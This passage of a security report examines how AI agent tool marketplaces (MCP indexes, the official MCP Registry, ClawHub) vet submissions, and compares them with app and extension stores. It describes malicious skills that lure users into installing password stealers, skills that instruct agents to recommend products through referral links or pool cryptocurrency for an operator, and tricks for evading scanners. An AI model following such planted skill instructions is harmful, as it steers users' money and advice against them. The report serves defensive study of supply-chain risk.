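| Curated catalogue | Chooses which tools to include | The tool met the operator's own rules |

A site can combine these arrangements, for example by adding security labels to an open index.

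### Open indexes

A mail server's author typically lists it in an open index by entering a name and the address of a GitHub repository. Li and Gao examined what such entries lead to. In June and July 2025, they collected 52,539 entries from four indexes (mcp.so, MCP Market, MCP Store and Pulse MCP) and about 14,500 servers from npm and Smithery.

Links in 1,379 index entries (2.6%) led to something that no longer existed. The rate was 6.75% at mcp.so and 0.14% at Pulse MCP. At MCP Store, 4.25% of entries led to an empty repository, and 10.11% had no README, the file that normally explains how to use the software.

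An attacker can sometimes take over a dead link. GitHub releases a deleted account's name after 90 days. If the mail server's author has deleted their account, anyone can then register the old name and put malicious code at the old address. The index entry works again and still seems to belong to the original author. Li and Gao found 212 entries whose account names were available to register.

Renamed accounts create a similar risk. GitHub redirects visitors from the old address to the new one, but the redirect ends if somebody registers the old name and recreates the repository. Another 304 entries were open to this attack. Together, the two problems affected about 1% of the index entries. The researchers didn't take over any accounts or look for people who had, so these are counts of vulnerable entries, not actual attacks. A repository that is newer than its entry in the index would be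 a warning sign.

Some authors exposed their servers more directly by publishing their GitHub access tokens, which work like passwords for programs. The site mcp.so lets authors display an example configuration and offers a template for GitHub's own server, which needs a token. Some authors misunderstood the template and pasted in their own token, even though their servers had nothing to do with GitHub. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens in 5,659 configurations, and five still worked in July 2025. Anyone who copied a working token could have planted instructions in an honest author's server. The site didn't reply to the researchers' report, but a repeat search found only one token, which had expired.

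Similar package names also make an impostor hard to notice. On npm, Li and Gao found 408 groups of server packages whose names differed only by an added part, as "mail-mcp" and "mail-mcp-server" would. In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. This doesn't prove deception, since several honest authors may well write servers for the same service.

An index with few dead links can still list many flawed servers. Li and Gao's program detected exploitable flaws in 4.4% of servers at mcp.so and 1.2% at MCP Store. Li and Gao suggest that MCP Store may vet its entries better, but it also had the most empty repositories and missing READMEs, which doesn't look like careful vetting. Pulse MCP had the fewest dead links, yet about 4.2% of its servers had detected flaws. The flaw rates may instead differ because the indexes attract different kinds of server.

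### A server that declared itself malicious

Song and colleagues wrote a weather server and submitted it to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama to test whether the sites examine submissions. By June 2025, the three sites listed over 7,000, 13,000 and 5,000 servers respectively. All three asked mainly for a name and a GitHub address, including Smithery, which Li and Gao class as a registry that hosts files.

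The server's only tool called a function named "get_weather_forcast". The researchers had left out a letter so that it would look like a harmless function, "get_weather_forecast", and had used blank lines to push it far down the file. The README stated that the server simulated malicious behaviour and explained how it worked.

MCP.so, Smithery and Glama all listed the server without a warning. MCP.so displayed no security labels at the time. Smithery put a "scanned" label on servers that automated tools had inspected. Glama gave every server a security label and labelled this one "safe to use".

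This is good evidence that none of the sites acted on the README, which a person could have read in a few minutes. It is much weaker evidence about how well they check code, because the suspicious function did nothing harmful. A scanner that examined the function and found no danger would have been right, and in that narrow sense Glama's label was accurate. Testing the code checks properly would have required something closer to working malware, which could have put users at risk.

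Smithery had been running mcp-scan on every listed server since April 2025 and showing the results on each server's page, according to *Registry-level MCP security* (2025). The scanner mainly checks tool descriptions, and the weather tool's description was harmless, so the server would probably have passed even if its code had contained working malware.

### The official MCP Registry

The Model Context Protocol project launched its own registry in September 2025 and still called it a preview in mid-2026. Each entry gives a server's name, where to find it and how to start it. The registry holds no code, according to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*.

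The mail server's developer would first publish the package on a registry such as npm, then submit an entry to the official registry under a name such as "com.example/mail". The official registry accepts that name only from someone who can prove they control example.com. For names that begin with "io.github", the submitter must control the matching GitHub account. Marketplaces then copy the entry, perhaps once an hour, and show it to developers.

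Some servers come as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Model Context Protocol also requires these images to carry a label with the server's registered name, so that people can't list someone else's image as their own. In 2026, GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* described a flaw in this check. The registry skipped the check and accepted the entry if the service storing the image refused to answer because it had received too many requests. For every other package type, the registry treated a failed request as an error.

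An entry is therefore fairly good evidence of who published it. This helps a developer who already knows that a trusted company owns example.com, but it helps much less when the name is unfamiliar, because a dishonest author can register a domain cheaply and pass the same check.

The registry leaves code scanning to package registries and marketplaces. Socket quotes Tadas Antanavicius, who works on the project, as saying that the first version would defer source-code scanning and defences against malicious tool descriptions. This leaves a gap for remote servers, because the registry accepts closed-source servers that run on their authors' machines, and npm has no package to scan for these. A marketplace can test a remote server from outside and read its tool descriptions, but it can't read the code unless the author provides it.

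The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work, but keep servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities, according to *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*. They have little capacity for active moderation, and the policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

Vetting depends heavily on people reporting problems. When Model Context Protocol (2025) launched the official registry, it invited users to flag malicious servers so that maintainers could remove them. The maintainers mark a removed entry as deleted but usually leave its details available, and each marketplace decides whether to drop its own copy. A malicious mail server could therefore be removed from the official registry but remain listed elsewhere.

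Model Context Protocol doesn't let publishers change the details of a version after publication, but the program behind a remote address can still change. Model Context Protocol also says that the ranking of servers is outside the scope of the registry's working group. Its terms of service warn publishers that marketplaces may add GitHub star counts or run their own scans. Developers should judge any star count or security grade beside an entry by the marketplace's methods, since the official registry didn't produce it.

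### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, started with open publishing and added screening after attacks began. According to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026), attackers published 28 malicious skills between 27 and 29 January 2026 and several hundred more by 2 February.

OpenSourceMalware counted 386 malicious skills, but it gives this figure both for the second wave and for the total. Its breakdown by author also includes at least one skill that it lists elsewhere as not malicious. Most of the skills posed as cryptocurrency trading tools. One account published 354 of them, including 28 copies of an "auto-updater" with slightly different names. Its skills had almost 7,000 downloads.

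The attackers persuaded users to install malware themselves. The instructions for a typical skill included a prominent warning that it needed an extra tool, which the user had to install by downloading a file or running a command. Either step installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys. Many of the malicious commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of the skill's main file. OpenSourceMalware found the first one within minutes and saw no evidence that ClawHub scanned its skills.

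Other companies' counts differed. According to Unit 42, Koi counted 341 malicious skills, and the security company Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the marketplace's first weeks were malicious.

### How ClawHub screens skills

In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill published on ClawHub. Jamieson O'Reilly, whose test skill had topped the marketplace's download chart in January, co-wrote the announcement.

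According to TechInformed, ClawHub calculates a hash of each skill's files, a short code that changes if the files change, and checks whether VirusTotal has already analysed them. If it hasn't, ClawHub uploads the files, and an AI system assesses what the code does. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also planned to rescan every active skill daily.

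By June, VirusTotal's result was one input to ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system. OpenClaw says ClawScan also checks a skill's instructions, files and declared permissions, along with findings from NVIDIA's SkillSpector. A powerful capability doesn't automatically make a skill malicious, and ClawScan checks whether the author has disclosed it, which should reduce false alarms.

Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard supplies further evidence but can't block a skill by itself, according to OpenClaw. It also can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until Tencent fixes the problem.

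Users see an audit status of Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious. A Pass means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. OpenClaw calls audits strong safety signals but doesn't guarantee that a skill is risk-free. It also tells users to check the owner, source, downloads and stars before installing, although downloads and stars are easy to fake.

On 10 March, ClawHub (2026) rated a skill for checking OpenClaw's settings benign, with high confidence, after a review by the model GPT-5-mini. The first advice after the verdict was for users to verify that they trust the skill's source. The audit therefore left that judgment to users, who might have hoped it would help them make it.

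Publishing on ClawHub remains open. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, signed-in users can report malicious or misleading listings, and ClawHub can hold or hide a listing or act against the publisher's account.

### What the five missed skills show

Unit 42 studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, while VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main screening systems. It found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked:

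- Two assistants for users of the trading site TradingView, both from the same account, sent the agent to a web page with a command that installed a password-stealing program.
- A skill called omnicogg installed similar malware. Its author had added 22 MB of padding to the file with the malicious command, which made it larger than many scanners accept.
- A financial adviser called money-radar fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website each time someone used it. It told the agent to recommend them through referral links, and the publisher could change the list at any time.
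- A skill called letssendit made agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could then buy a new token at the lowest price before the agents received any, and sell at a profit once outsiders started buying.

OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. The two TradingView skills used the same kind of lure as more than 300 skills from the first waves, but ClawHub gave one a Pass and the other no verdict. The security company JFrog had publicly described omnicogg in March, yet people could still download it in mid-May, and its audit page showed an overall pass. Daily rescans can't detect anything in a file that the scanner skips each time because it is too large.

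The last two skills are hard to catch for a different reason. They made money by steering agents' advice and transactions, so an antivirus engine had little to detect. Recognising them requires judging whether the author is treating users honestly.

The number five can't tell us what share of malicious skills ClawHub missed, because Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it examined or how many malicious ones ClawHub blocked. If *m* is the number missed and *b* the number blocked, the miss rate is

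*m* / (*m* + *b*).

If five were missed, the rate would be 0.5% with 995 blocked and 50% with five blocked. *m* is at least five, since Unit 42 may have overlooked others.

The fall from 386 malicious skills to five also doesn't show that screening removed nearly all of them. One account published 354 of the 386, and many of these were near-copies, so a limit on duplicates could have stopped most of them without detecting any malware. The number of accounts publishing malicious skills fell from seven to at most four. The two searches also counted different things, since OpenSourceMalware was tracking skills that spread password-stealing malware, while Unit 42 included two financial schemes. Some attackers may have moved to other marketplaces for reasons unrelated to screening.

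A random sample would be more informative. Suppose reviewers carefully read 3,000 randomly chosen skills that ClawHub had passed and found none malicious. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for guardrail trials, the true share of malicious skills would probably be below 1 in 1,000. Among 84,000 skills, about as many as Yang and colleagues collected scan reports for, that could still mean up to 84 malicious ones. ClawHub could measure its miss rate separately by privately running known malicious skills through its screening.

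ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported in November that another marketplace, skills.sh, still listed a malicious skill and showed it as having passed three independent audits. The attacker's skills contained a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, and the updater loaded malicious code from the same folder.

*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security company AIR got a fake skill past Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners. The skill was harmless, so the scanners weren't clearly wrong to pass it. Attackers can also wait until the checks are over. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers cloning skills and adding malicious code later.

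### Curated catalogues

Docker, Anthropic and OpenAI run catalogues or directories of agent tools. A listing in a curated catalogue can help answer all four of a developer's questions if reviewers try the tool, read its code, find out who wrote it and check it again after updates. But a catalogue can also be called curated when its operator checks only that each tool works and is accurately described. Developers should look for written review rules before relying on the operator's reputation.

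The checks may also depend on what the customer pays for. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026), Anthropic opened a marketplace of skills and plugins to companies on its Team plan in February 2026. In August, it began scanning these add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. It tells other customers to read the code themselves. The scan doesn't cover Anthropic's directory of connectors, which link Claude to outside tools and data.

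## What app stores, extension stores and package registries show about vetting

Unit 42 couldn't determine from its search what share of malicious skills ClawHub misses, but researchers have measured vetting in older marketplaces for years. npm and PyPI let anyone publish immediately and remove malware when someone finds it. Google Play and the Chrome Web Store check submissions first, with automated tests and human reviewers. Apple reviews every app before it enters the App Store and uses software to help reviewers decide where to look. Installs from a vetted store seem less likely to be harmful, but harmful items that get through can stay for months.

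### Removing malware after publication

Malware makes up a small share of PyPI uploads. *MalGuard* (2025) covers all 64,348 packages uploaded between 21 December 2024 and 28 January 2025. Its detector flagged 144, and manual review confirmed that 113 were malicious, or about 1 in 570 uploads. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* (2025) found about 2.5 malicious packages a day among 91,949 packages over 37 days, or about 1 in 1,000. Both figures are minimums because they leave out malware that the detectors missed.

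Registries can remove malware quickly when it appears in a popular package. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing npm or PyPI packages. The 41 malicious versions stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most 2.5 days where the removal time is known. A developer who waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided 36 of them, and one who waited a week would have avoided 40.

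These were documented attacks, and several hit packages with so many users that someone was likely to notice the malware. Malware in obscure packages can stay up much longer. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud service and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, or about 28 a day, some of them probably by bots. Waiting a week before installing it would have protected hardly anyone. A tool server by an unknown author is more like this package than like a famous one.

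Even fast removal comes too late for people who have already installed a malicious package. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 94.4% of the malicious packages it analysed attacked during installation. Removal from PyPI also doesn't delete copies held elsewhere, and the paper found over 4,500 malicious packages in major mirrors.

### How long malware stays in the Chrome Web Store

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) studied 10,426 browser extensions that Google removed as malware between July 2020 and May 2023. Google removed them an average of 380 days after their last update. Hsu and colleagues call this a minimum for how long the extensions were harmful before removal, since an extension may have been harmful before its last update. But older extensions could load code from outside the store, so some may have become harmful after their last update, and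 the figure would be too high for those.

*Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador, 2024) collected Google's labels for extensions it had removed from the Chrome Web Store. Extensions labelled as malware had stayed in the store for a median of 282 days. Of all the extensions that broke the store's rules, Google removed at most 13% within a month.

Removal from one store doesn't guarantee removal from another. Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass (2026), in *Two Heads are Better Than One*, found 11 malicious extensions in Microsoft's Edge store after Google had removed the Chrome versions as malware. The Edge versions had almost 134,000 users and had stayed up for an average of 551 days after the Chrome removals. When the researchers reported seven malicious extensions in December 2025, Microsoft removed five within a day, so the long delay had little to do with how hard the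 extensions were to judge once reported.

The malicious extensions that Hsu and colleagues studied had 280 million users in total, counting each person once per extension. A quarter of these extensions had more than 5,000 users each, compared with a threshold of 220 for the top quarter of extensions with no known problem. Attackers may work harder to attract users, or Google may be more likely to find malware that many people have installed. Either way, a few thousand users are little reassurance that an extension is safe.

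User ratings didn't help identify malware either. Among extensions with ratings, the median was 4.997 out of 5 for malware and 5 for extensions with no known problem. About half of the malicious extensions had no ratings. Fake reviews could have raised some scores, and users may not have noticed what the extensions were doing.

That June, Google (2024) said it had found malware in less than 1% of the year's installs from the Chrome Web Store. This is more reassuring than the research but consistent with it, because a small share of a very large number of installs can still affect millions of people. The figure also excludes malware that Google hadn't yet found, and with a median of 282 days before removal, some of the malware installed in early 2024 would still have been undetected in June.

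The number of malicious extensions is uncertain. Google had removed about 4% of the extensions that Hsu and colleagues studied as malware, compared with about 1.5% of those studied by Moreno and colleagues, whose data covered a longer period. Google's inconsistent labelling may explain part of the difference. Moreno and colleagues found that Google had given nearly identical extensions different labels: malware, policy violation and minor policy violation. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the stated reason for removing an extension sometimes changed even though the extension hadn't.

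### Checking for copies of known malware

Google should have recognised many of the bad extensions. Moreno and colleagues built a program that compares how extensions behave, and estimated that 86% of rule-breaking extensions closely resembled something Google had already taken down. Hsu and colleagues describe nine screenshot extensions with the same background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in that time.

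Comparing each submission with past removals would take fairly little effort, but a match isn't enough to decide a case, since honest authors also share code. Hsu and colleagues found 1,397 extensions with an identical script, probably copied from a tutorial or forum. And when attackers copy a legitimate product, such as the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, the original looks just like the malware.

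An antivirus database can miss most of the malware in an extension store. Moreno and colleagues searched VirusTotal, the service that ClawHub also uses, for the 5,647 extensions that Google had labelled malware. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of them. Another 3% were in its database, but no antivirus engine had flagged them. Most of the extensions were missed because nobody had submitted the files. ClawHub avoids that problem by uploading each skill, but a clean result is still weak evidence if the engines mostly miss this kind of malware.

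### Why a safer store can deliver more bad installs

The best comparison of a vetted store with other sources comes from Android. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) used data from 12 million phones and tablets with a security company's app installed. It traced 412 million installs, recorded between June and September 2019, to their source. The study counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, so the category includes aggressive advertising software as well as malware.

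Google Play delivered 87.2% of all installs and 67.5% of the unwanted ones. Alternative app markets delivered 5.7% of all installs and 10.4% of the unwanted ones. An install from an alternative market was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play.

| Source | Installs | Unwanted installs | Share unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 872,000 | 6,750 | 0.77% |
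| Alternative markets | 57,000 | 1,040 | 1.82% |
| Restored backups and phone transfers | 20,000 | 480 | 2.4% |
| Software from phone makers and carriers | 4,000 | 600 | 15% |

An install from an alternative market was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play (1.82/0.77). But Google Play delivered more than six times as many unwanted installs as all the alternative markets together, because it had 15 times as many installs overall. The rate is more useful to a user choosing where to get an app, but someone trying to reduce the total number of unwanted installs would look first at Google Play.

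Kotzias and colleagues describe alternative markets as five times riskier than Google Play, because 3.2% of the distinct app files installed from them were unwanted, compared with 0.6% for Google Play. That calculation counts each file once, however many people installed it, but an attacker who gets past review in a big store can reach a large audience. The gap is smaller when we count installs, because unwanted apps on Google Play were more popular, relative to the store's other apps, than those in alternative markets.

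Alternative markets also varied widely. In Amazon's market, 0.7% of files were unwanted, compared with 11.7% in Huawei's. Kotzias and colleagues credit Google Play's low rate to its defences, which is plausible, but the markets also serve different countries and offer different apps, and the study can't separate the effect of vetting from these differences.

### What rejection totals leave out

Stores mostly publish figures about what they stopped. Google reports that it blocked 1.75 million rule-breaking apps from Google Play in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. BusinessGhana's *Google says its AI systems helped deter Play Store malware in 2025* gives the number of blocked apps in 2024 as 2.36 million. Google attributes the decline to better defences that discourage attackers.

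That may be right, but the total would also fall if review caught a smaller share of bad apps. Suppose developers submit *a* bad apps and review catches a share *d* of them:

rejected = *a* × *d*, and missed = *a* × (1 − *d*).

An app store would reject about 1.75 million bad apps if 1.8 million were submitted and review caught 97.2% of them, or if 2.5 million were submitted and review caught 70%. It would miss about 50,000 in the first case and 750,000 in the second.

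Rejections aren't all about safety, either. According to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025, which can include several for the same app, and rejected 2.1 million, or 23%. Apple's "performance" category had the most rejections, at 1.35 million, compared with about 151,000 in its "safety" category.

Another Apple figure is more useful because it counts apps that passed review. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) says that the company removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 because their developers had submitted them as ordinary games or utilities, such as puzzles or calculators, then altered them after approval to commit financial fraud. That is about 2.7% of the 2.17 million apps in the store, although Apple may have approved some of the removed apps in earlier years.

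The 59,000 is a minimum because it covers only the apps Apple caught. Apple doesn't say how long those apps were available or how many people used them. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) notes that deceptive apps still sometimes get past Apple's reviewers.

There is even less evidence about extensions for code editors. *JavaSith* (2025), which presents a tool for analysing extensions, cites security companies' reports of VS Code extensions that mined cryptocurrency or stole information. These cases show that harmful extensions exist, but not how often people install them.

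### Store badges

Some stores put badges such as "featured" or "verified" on selected listings. "Verified" usually refers to the publisher's identity and "featured" to the store's opinion of the product, so neither badge necessarily means that anyone read the code closely. Google lists app badges among the features that help people make informed choices, but its report on 2025 gives no figure for how many apps with badges turned out to be harmful.

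A badge can also remain after the facts it was based on have changed. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) cites two cases in which attackers put malicious code into legitimate extensions. One affected at least 3.2 million users, and the other, the Cyberhaven breach, involved extensions with 2.6 million users. If a store had given one of these extensions a badge before the attack, the badge might have been deserved then, but it would no longer have applied to the code users were running.

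Badges probably make extensions more attractive to take over, since the attacker gains a trusted extension's reputation as well as its users. A badge would be more useful if it showed which version the store had reviewed and disappeared when the code changed.

### What review costs

Review delays urgent security fixes as well as malware, and Apple's transparency report doesn't include how long developers waited. Review also takes a lot of work. Apple handled about 25,000 submissions a day in 2025.

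A registry can limit the delay by having people read only what a detector flags. *One Detector Fits All* describes a detector set to flag about 0.1% of harmless packages. On PyPI, it produced about two false alarms and 2.5 real ones a day, so reviewers would have had to read four or five packages a day instead of about 2,500. For a company that used only 1,596 packages, a more sensitive setting with a 10% false positive rate still produced only 1.24 false alarms a day. Nobody would review the malware that the detector misses before it is published.

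Reviewers also reject or remove honest work. In 2025, Apple approved 387,087 submissions it had first rejected, equal to about 18% of its rejections. Many developers had presumably fixed a real problem, so this isn't an error rate. Developers appealed 26,305 app removals that year, and Apple restored 423 apps, equal to 1.6% of appeals. Apple says most of the appeals concerned apps it had removed for fraud or illegality. But Apple decides the appeals itself, so the low success rate could mean that it makes few mistakes or that it seldom admits them.

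A store that can remove an app can also use that power against a competitor. In May 2026, the makers of Rave, an app for watching films together, filed antitrust lawsuits over Apple's August 2025 removal of the app. According to *apple shares app store safety stats* (2026), they say Apple gave only unspecified allegations of fraud and vague concerns about content. These are one side's claims in a legal dispute, but they show why developers want specific reasons for a removal, since outsiders otherwise can't tell whether the decision was about safety or business.

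Governments can use the same power. In 2025, Apple removed 2,045 apps because governments demanded it, including 1,213 after demands from Russia. It removed each app only where the government that demanded it had authority.

Stores have addressed some of these objections. Google offers checks for common reasons for rejection, which developers can run before submitting an app. It has also created accounts that let students and hobbyists distribute apps to a limited number of devices without full identity verification. Publishing the reason for each removal would help too, but Chaudhry and colleagues found no published reason for 72% of removals from the Chrome Web Store, and Edge and Firefox don't publish reasons at all. Developers may have made some of the Chrome removals themselves.

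Competition between stores gives rejected developers an alternative, but it gives malware distributors one too, as the extensions that survived on Edge show. Stores could share evidence about malware and still decide for themselves what to list.

### Which findings apply to agent tools

Several of these findings probably apply to tool servers and skills. Comparing new skills with those already removed should help catch malicious ones, because attackers on ClawHub also published many near-copies. Marketplaces that copy the official MCP Registry could keep listing malicious servers after the registry removes them, much as Edge's store kept extensions that Google had removed. User ratings are unlikely to expose a dishonest tool server either.

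The exact rates are less likely to carry over, partly because stores can inspect apps and extensions in ways that don't work for every agent tool. Chrome extensions must declare which websites and browser functions they need access to, and a request for access to all websites leads to a closer review. Hsu and colleagues found that malicious extensions tended to list many separate Google addresses instead, possibly to avoid that review. The declaration still gives reviewers something to check. A local tool server usually has the same access as the program that starts it, so a registry can't use a list of requested permissions to decide which servers to review most closely.

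Agent tools also differ from apps because their descriptions can contain hidden instructions for the model, so reviewers have to check the description as well as the code. A misleading app store description can persuade someone to install an app, but it does not affect how the phone works. Tool descriptions are short enough for a person to review in full, provided the registry shows reviewers the same text that the model receives.

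Remote code is probably the hardest difference to deal with. Chrome's newer extension format, Manifest V3, requires developers to include all of an extension's code in the package they submit, so that reviewers can examine everything that will run. This requirement alone doesn't stop malware, and 40% of the malicious extensions in Moreno and colleagues' data already used the new format. Remote tool servers can't meet the requirement because their code stays with their developers, so a registry would have to keep testing them for as long as it lists them.

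## Publisher identity, signed builds and changes after approval

Few developers can review a tool again each time it changes. They can more easily check who published it, which source code it came from, and whether it has changed since they approved it, though a dishonest author can pass all of these checks.

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name or domain verification | The publisher controlled an account or domain | Whether the publisher is honest, or is the company that the name suggests |
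| Build attestation | A particular build process produced this file, starting from particular source code | Whether the code and the build process are safe |
| Pinning | The installed version or file is the one the developer approved | Whether the approved one was safe |

### Names and domains

The official MCP Registry ties each name to a GitHub account or domain that the publisher controls. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) found that 71.8% of the registry's names belong to GitHub accounts and the rest to verified domains. Anyone can open a GitHub account for free, so developers can learn little about who the author is from most of these names.

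The check is more useful for keeping a name with the same publisher over time. Bharti recorded 764 names that disappeared from the registry and later came back. Without name checks, a stranger could have claimed any of them in the meantime, but this registry would have required control of the same account or domain.

Package registries have a similar system of scopes. In the name "@example/mail", the scope is "@example", and npm lets only members of the organisation that owns the scope publish under it. But npm gives an unclaimed scope to whoever asks first, without checking trademarks, according to SafeDep's *npm Scope Squatting*. A stranger may be able to register "@example-ai" even if a company already uses "@example".

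ClawHub had the same rule as npm but didn't always enforce it. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that 557 of the marketplace's 1,508 plugins had a scope in their names. The company Manifold Security found that 23 of these used the marketplace operators' own scopes, "@openclaw" or "@clawhub", but belonged to unrelated accounts. All 23 could run code.

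One of the 23 ClawHub plugins that misused official organization names was "@openclaw/security-gate", a security review plugin that a developer could easily have taken for an official product. ClawHub's scanner passed it and 16 of the others as clean, according to HEAL Security's *23 ClawHub Plugins Abuse Official Org Scopes*. The scanner may have been right about the code, because Manifold reviewed all 23 plugins by hand and found nothing malicious. But the names misled people about who published the plugins, which a code scan doesn't check. ClawHub unlisted the plugins within two days of Manifold's report, and people can now dispute the ownership of a name through a form described in OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*.

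An impostor can also leave the scope out. In June 2026, someone published an npm package called "mcp-server-postgres", imitating an official database server whose name has a scope. When installed, the package sent the machine's name and current folder to an outside address, according to OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database.

A developer who wants a particular company's server should therefore follow the link to the package from that company's own website, because a registry search for the company's name can't establish that a package is the company's own.

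### Build attestations

If a mail server's source code is on GitHub and its package is on npm, the two may differ, because an author can upload any file to npm. A build attestation, a signed record of which source code and build process produced a package, lets a developer check whether the package was built from the code on GitHub.

A build service such as GitHub Actions fetches one exact version of the source code, follows the project's build instructions and computes a hash of the finished package. A signed record lists the hash, the source version and the location of the build instructions. Before installing the package, the developer's software verifies the signature and checks that the recorded hash matches the file it received from npm. If both checks succeed, the developer knows which source code the package was built from, but somebody still has to read that code.

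A missing attestation can also expose some attacks that use stolen passwords. If every earlier release has an attestation and the newest one doesn't, someone may have uploaded it from their own machine. This helps the developer only if the installer or a person notices that the attestation is missing.

Build instructions matter as much as source code. *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a report by researchers at the security company Zenity, describes a fake PyPI package called paperclip-ai. Its public source code looked harmless, but its build process downloaded files that the attacker had uploaded by hand and published those instead. PyPI accepted the upload through OIDC, a login method that identifies the build process and needs no stored password. An attestation for such a package could correctly name the repository and build process and still mislead anyone who read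 only the source code.

In Schipper's September 2026 index, 2,122 of 74,101 tool servers (2.9%) had a build attestation. All of these were among the 5,143 servers (6.9%) published on npm or PyPI, 41% of which had one. Schipper describes the other 68,958 servers as repositories that people copy and run, with nothing cryptographic to check.

The index may miss some packages. In the official registry, 73.1% of version records list a package, but those packages include container images, and each server is counted once per version. Coverage is probably better among servers that companies maintain professionally than among the thousands of small projects in Schipper's index.

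A missing attestation is weak evidence against a small project, since most honest projects don't have one either. Having one is also weak evidence of honesty, because a dishonest author can use the same free build service. By Spence's test, an attestation is evidence of where a package came from, but not of its author's intentions.

### Pinning a version or a hash

Pinning means fixing an installation to one exact version or file hash. A developer who pins the mail server to version 1.4.2 won't receive 1.4.3 automatically. Pinning to a version requires trusting the registry to keep delivering the same file under that number. A hash removes the need for that trust, because the installer computes the hash of the file it receives and rejects the file if the hash doesn't match the recorded one.

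Developers who take code directly from GitHub can pin it to a tag or a commit. The owner can move a tag such as "v1.4.2" to different code. A commit identifier is a hash of the project's contents and history, so the owner can't change the code without changing the identifier.

Pinning keeps a tool at the version the developer chose, whether or not that version is safe. If version 1.4.2 already steals messages, a developer who pins its hash will keep running that same version.

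### How often listings change

Kraishan's *Same Name, Different Server* measured how often servers in the official registry change what they advertise. Of 21,643 servers in August 2026, 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared each version's description, packages and remote addresses with those of the version before it.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
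|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote addresses | 51.1% |
| At least one silent change | 40.6% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 4.2% |

A change is silent if the server's identifiers stay the same while its description or destination changes. Most silent changes were probably harmless, since every rewording of a description counts as silent and 36.4% of the servers had reworded theirs.

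The 370 servers that moved to a different host deserve more attention, because the new host receives whatever the agent sends. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The 4.2% also understates how common moves are among remote servers, because it includes servers with no remote address, and only 35.9% of version records list one. If the same share of the 8,900 servers had a remote address, about one remote server in nine would have moved.

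Servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of a high-severity scanner finding. Kraishan suggests that both reflect careless development. The comparison didn't control for project size or how people connect to the server, so a silent change is a reason to review the server again but not evidence of a flaw.

Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was less than a day. New authors often correct a listing just after publishing it, which would explain much of this. But if a developer approves a server on its first day, its author may still be editing it.

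Bharti followed the same registry from 30 April to 28 July 2026 and found that 75.2% of the 18,748 servers observed at least ten times never changed their entries. This is compatible with Kraishan's 51.1% because that figure leaves out servers with only one version. Kraishan's figure is 21% when all 21,643 servers are counted, close to the 24.8% that changed in Bharti's data.

Bharti also shows why a daily rate of change is misleading. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If each day's changes affected a random set of servers, the share that changed at least once in 30 days would be

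1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%.

The measured share was 11.9%, because the same servers changed repeatedly. The busiest 5% of servers made 61% of all the changes.

### When to check again

Bharti tested whether re-checking the servers that had changed most often would catch later changes. Re-checking the top 5%, ranked by past changes to their descriptions, caught only about 20% of the already-listed servers whose descriptions changed later. Few servers had any earlier change to rank them by, and about half of the later changes were to servers that joined after the ranking.

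Bharti instead advises anyone who scans the registry to store a hash of each description and re-check the description whenever its hash changes. That would have meant about 39 checks a day in the last month of the study. Bharti also recommends re-checking the whole registry regularly. For about 19,000 servers, this takes 2,700 checks a day if done weekly, or 630 if done monthly.

These studies cover only the registry listing. The registry limits each server's description to 100 characters and doesn't store the tool descriptions that the model reads. The publisher of a server in Bharti's stable 75% could have rewritten every tool description without changing the listing.

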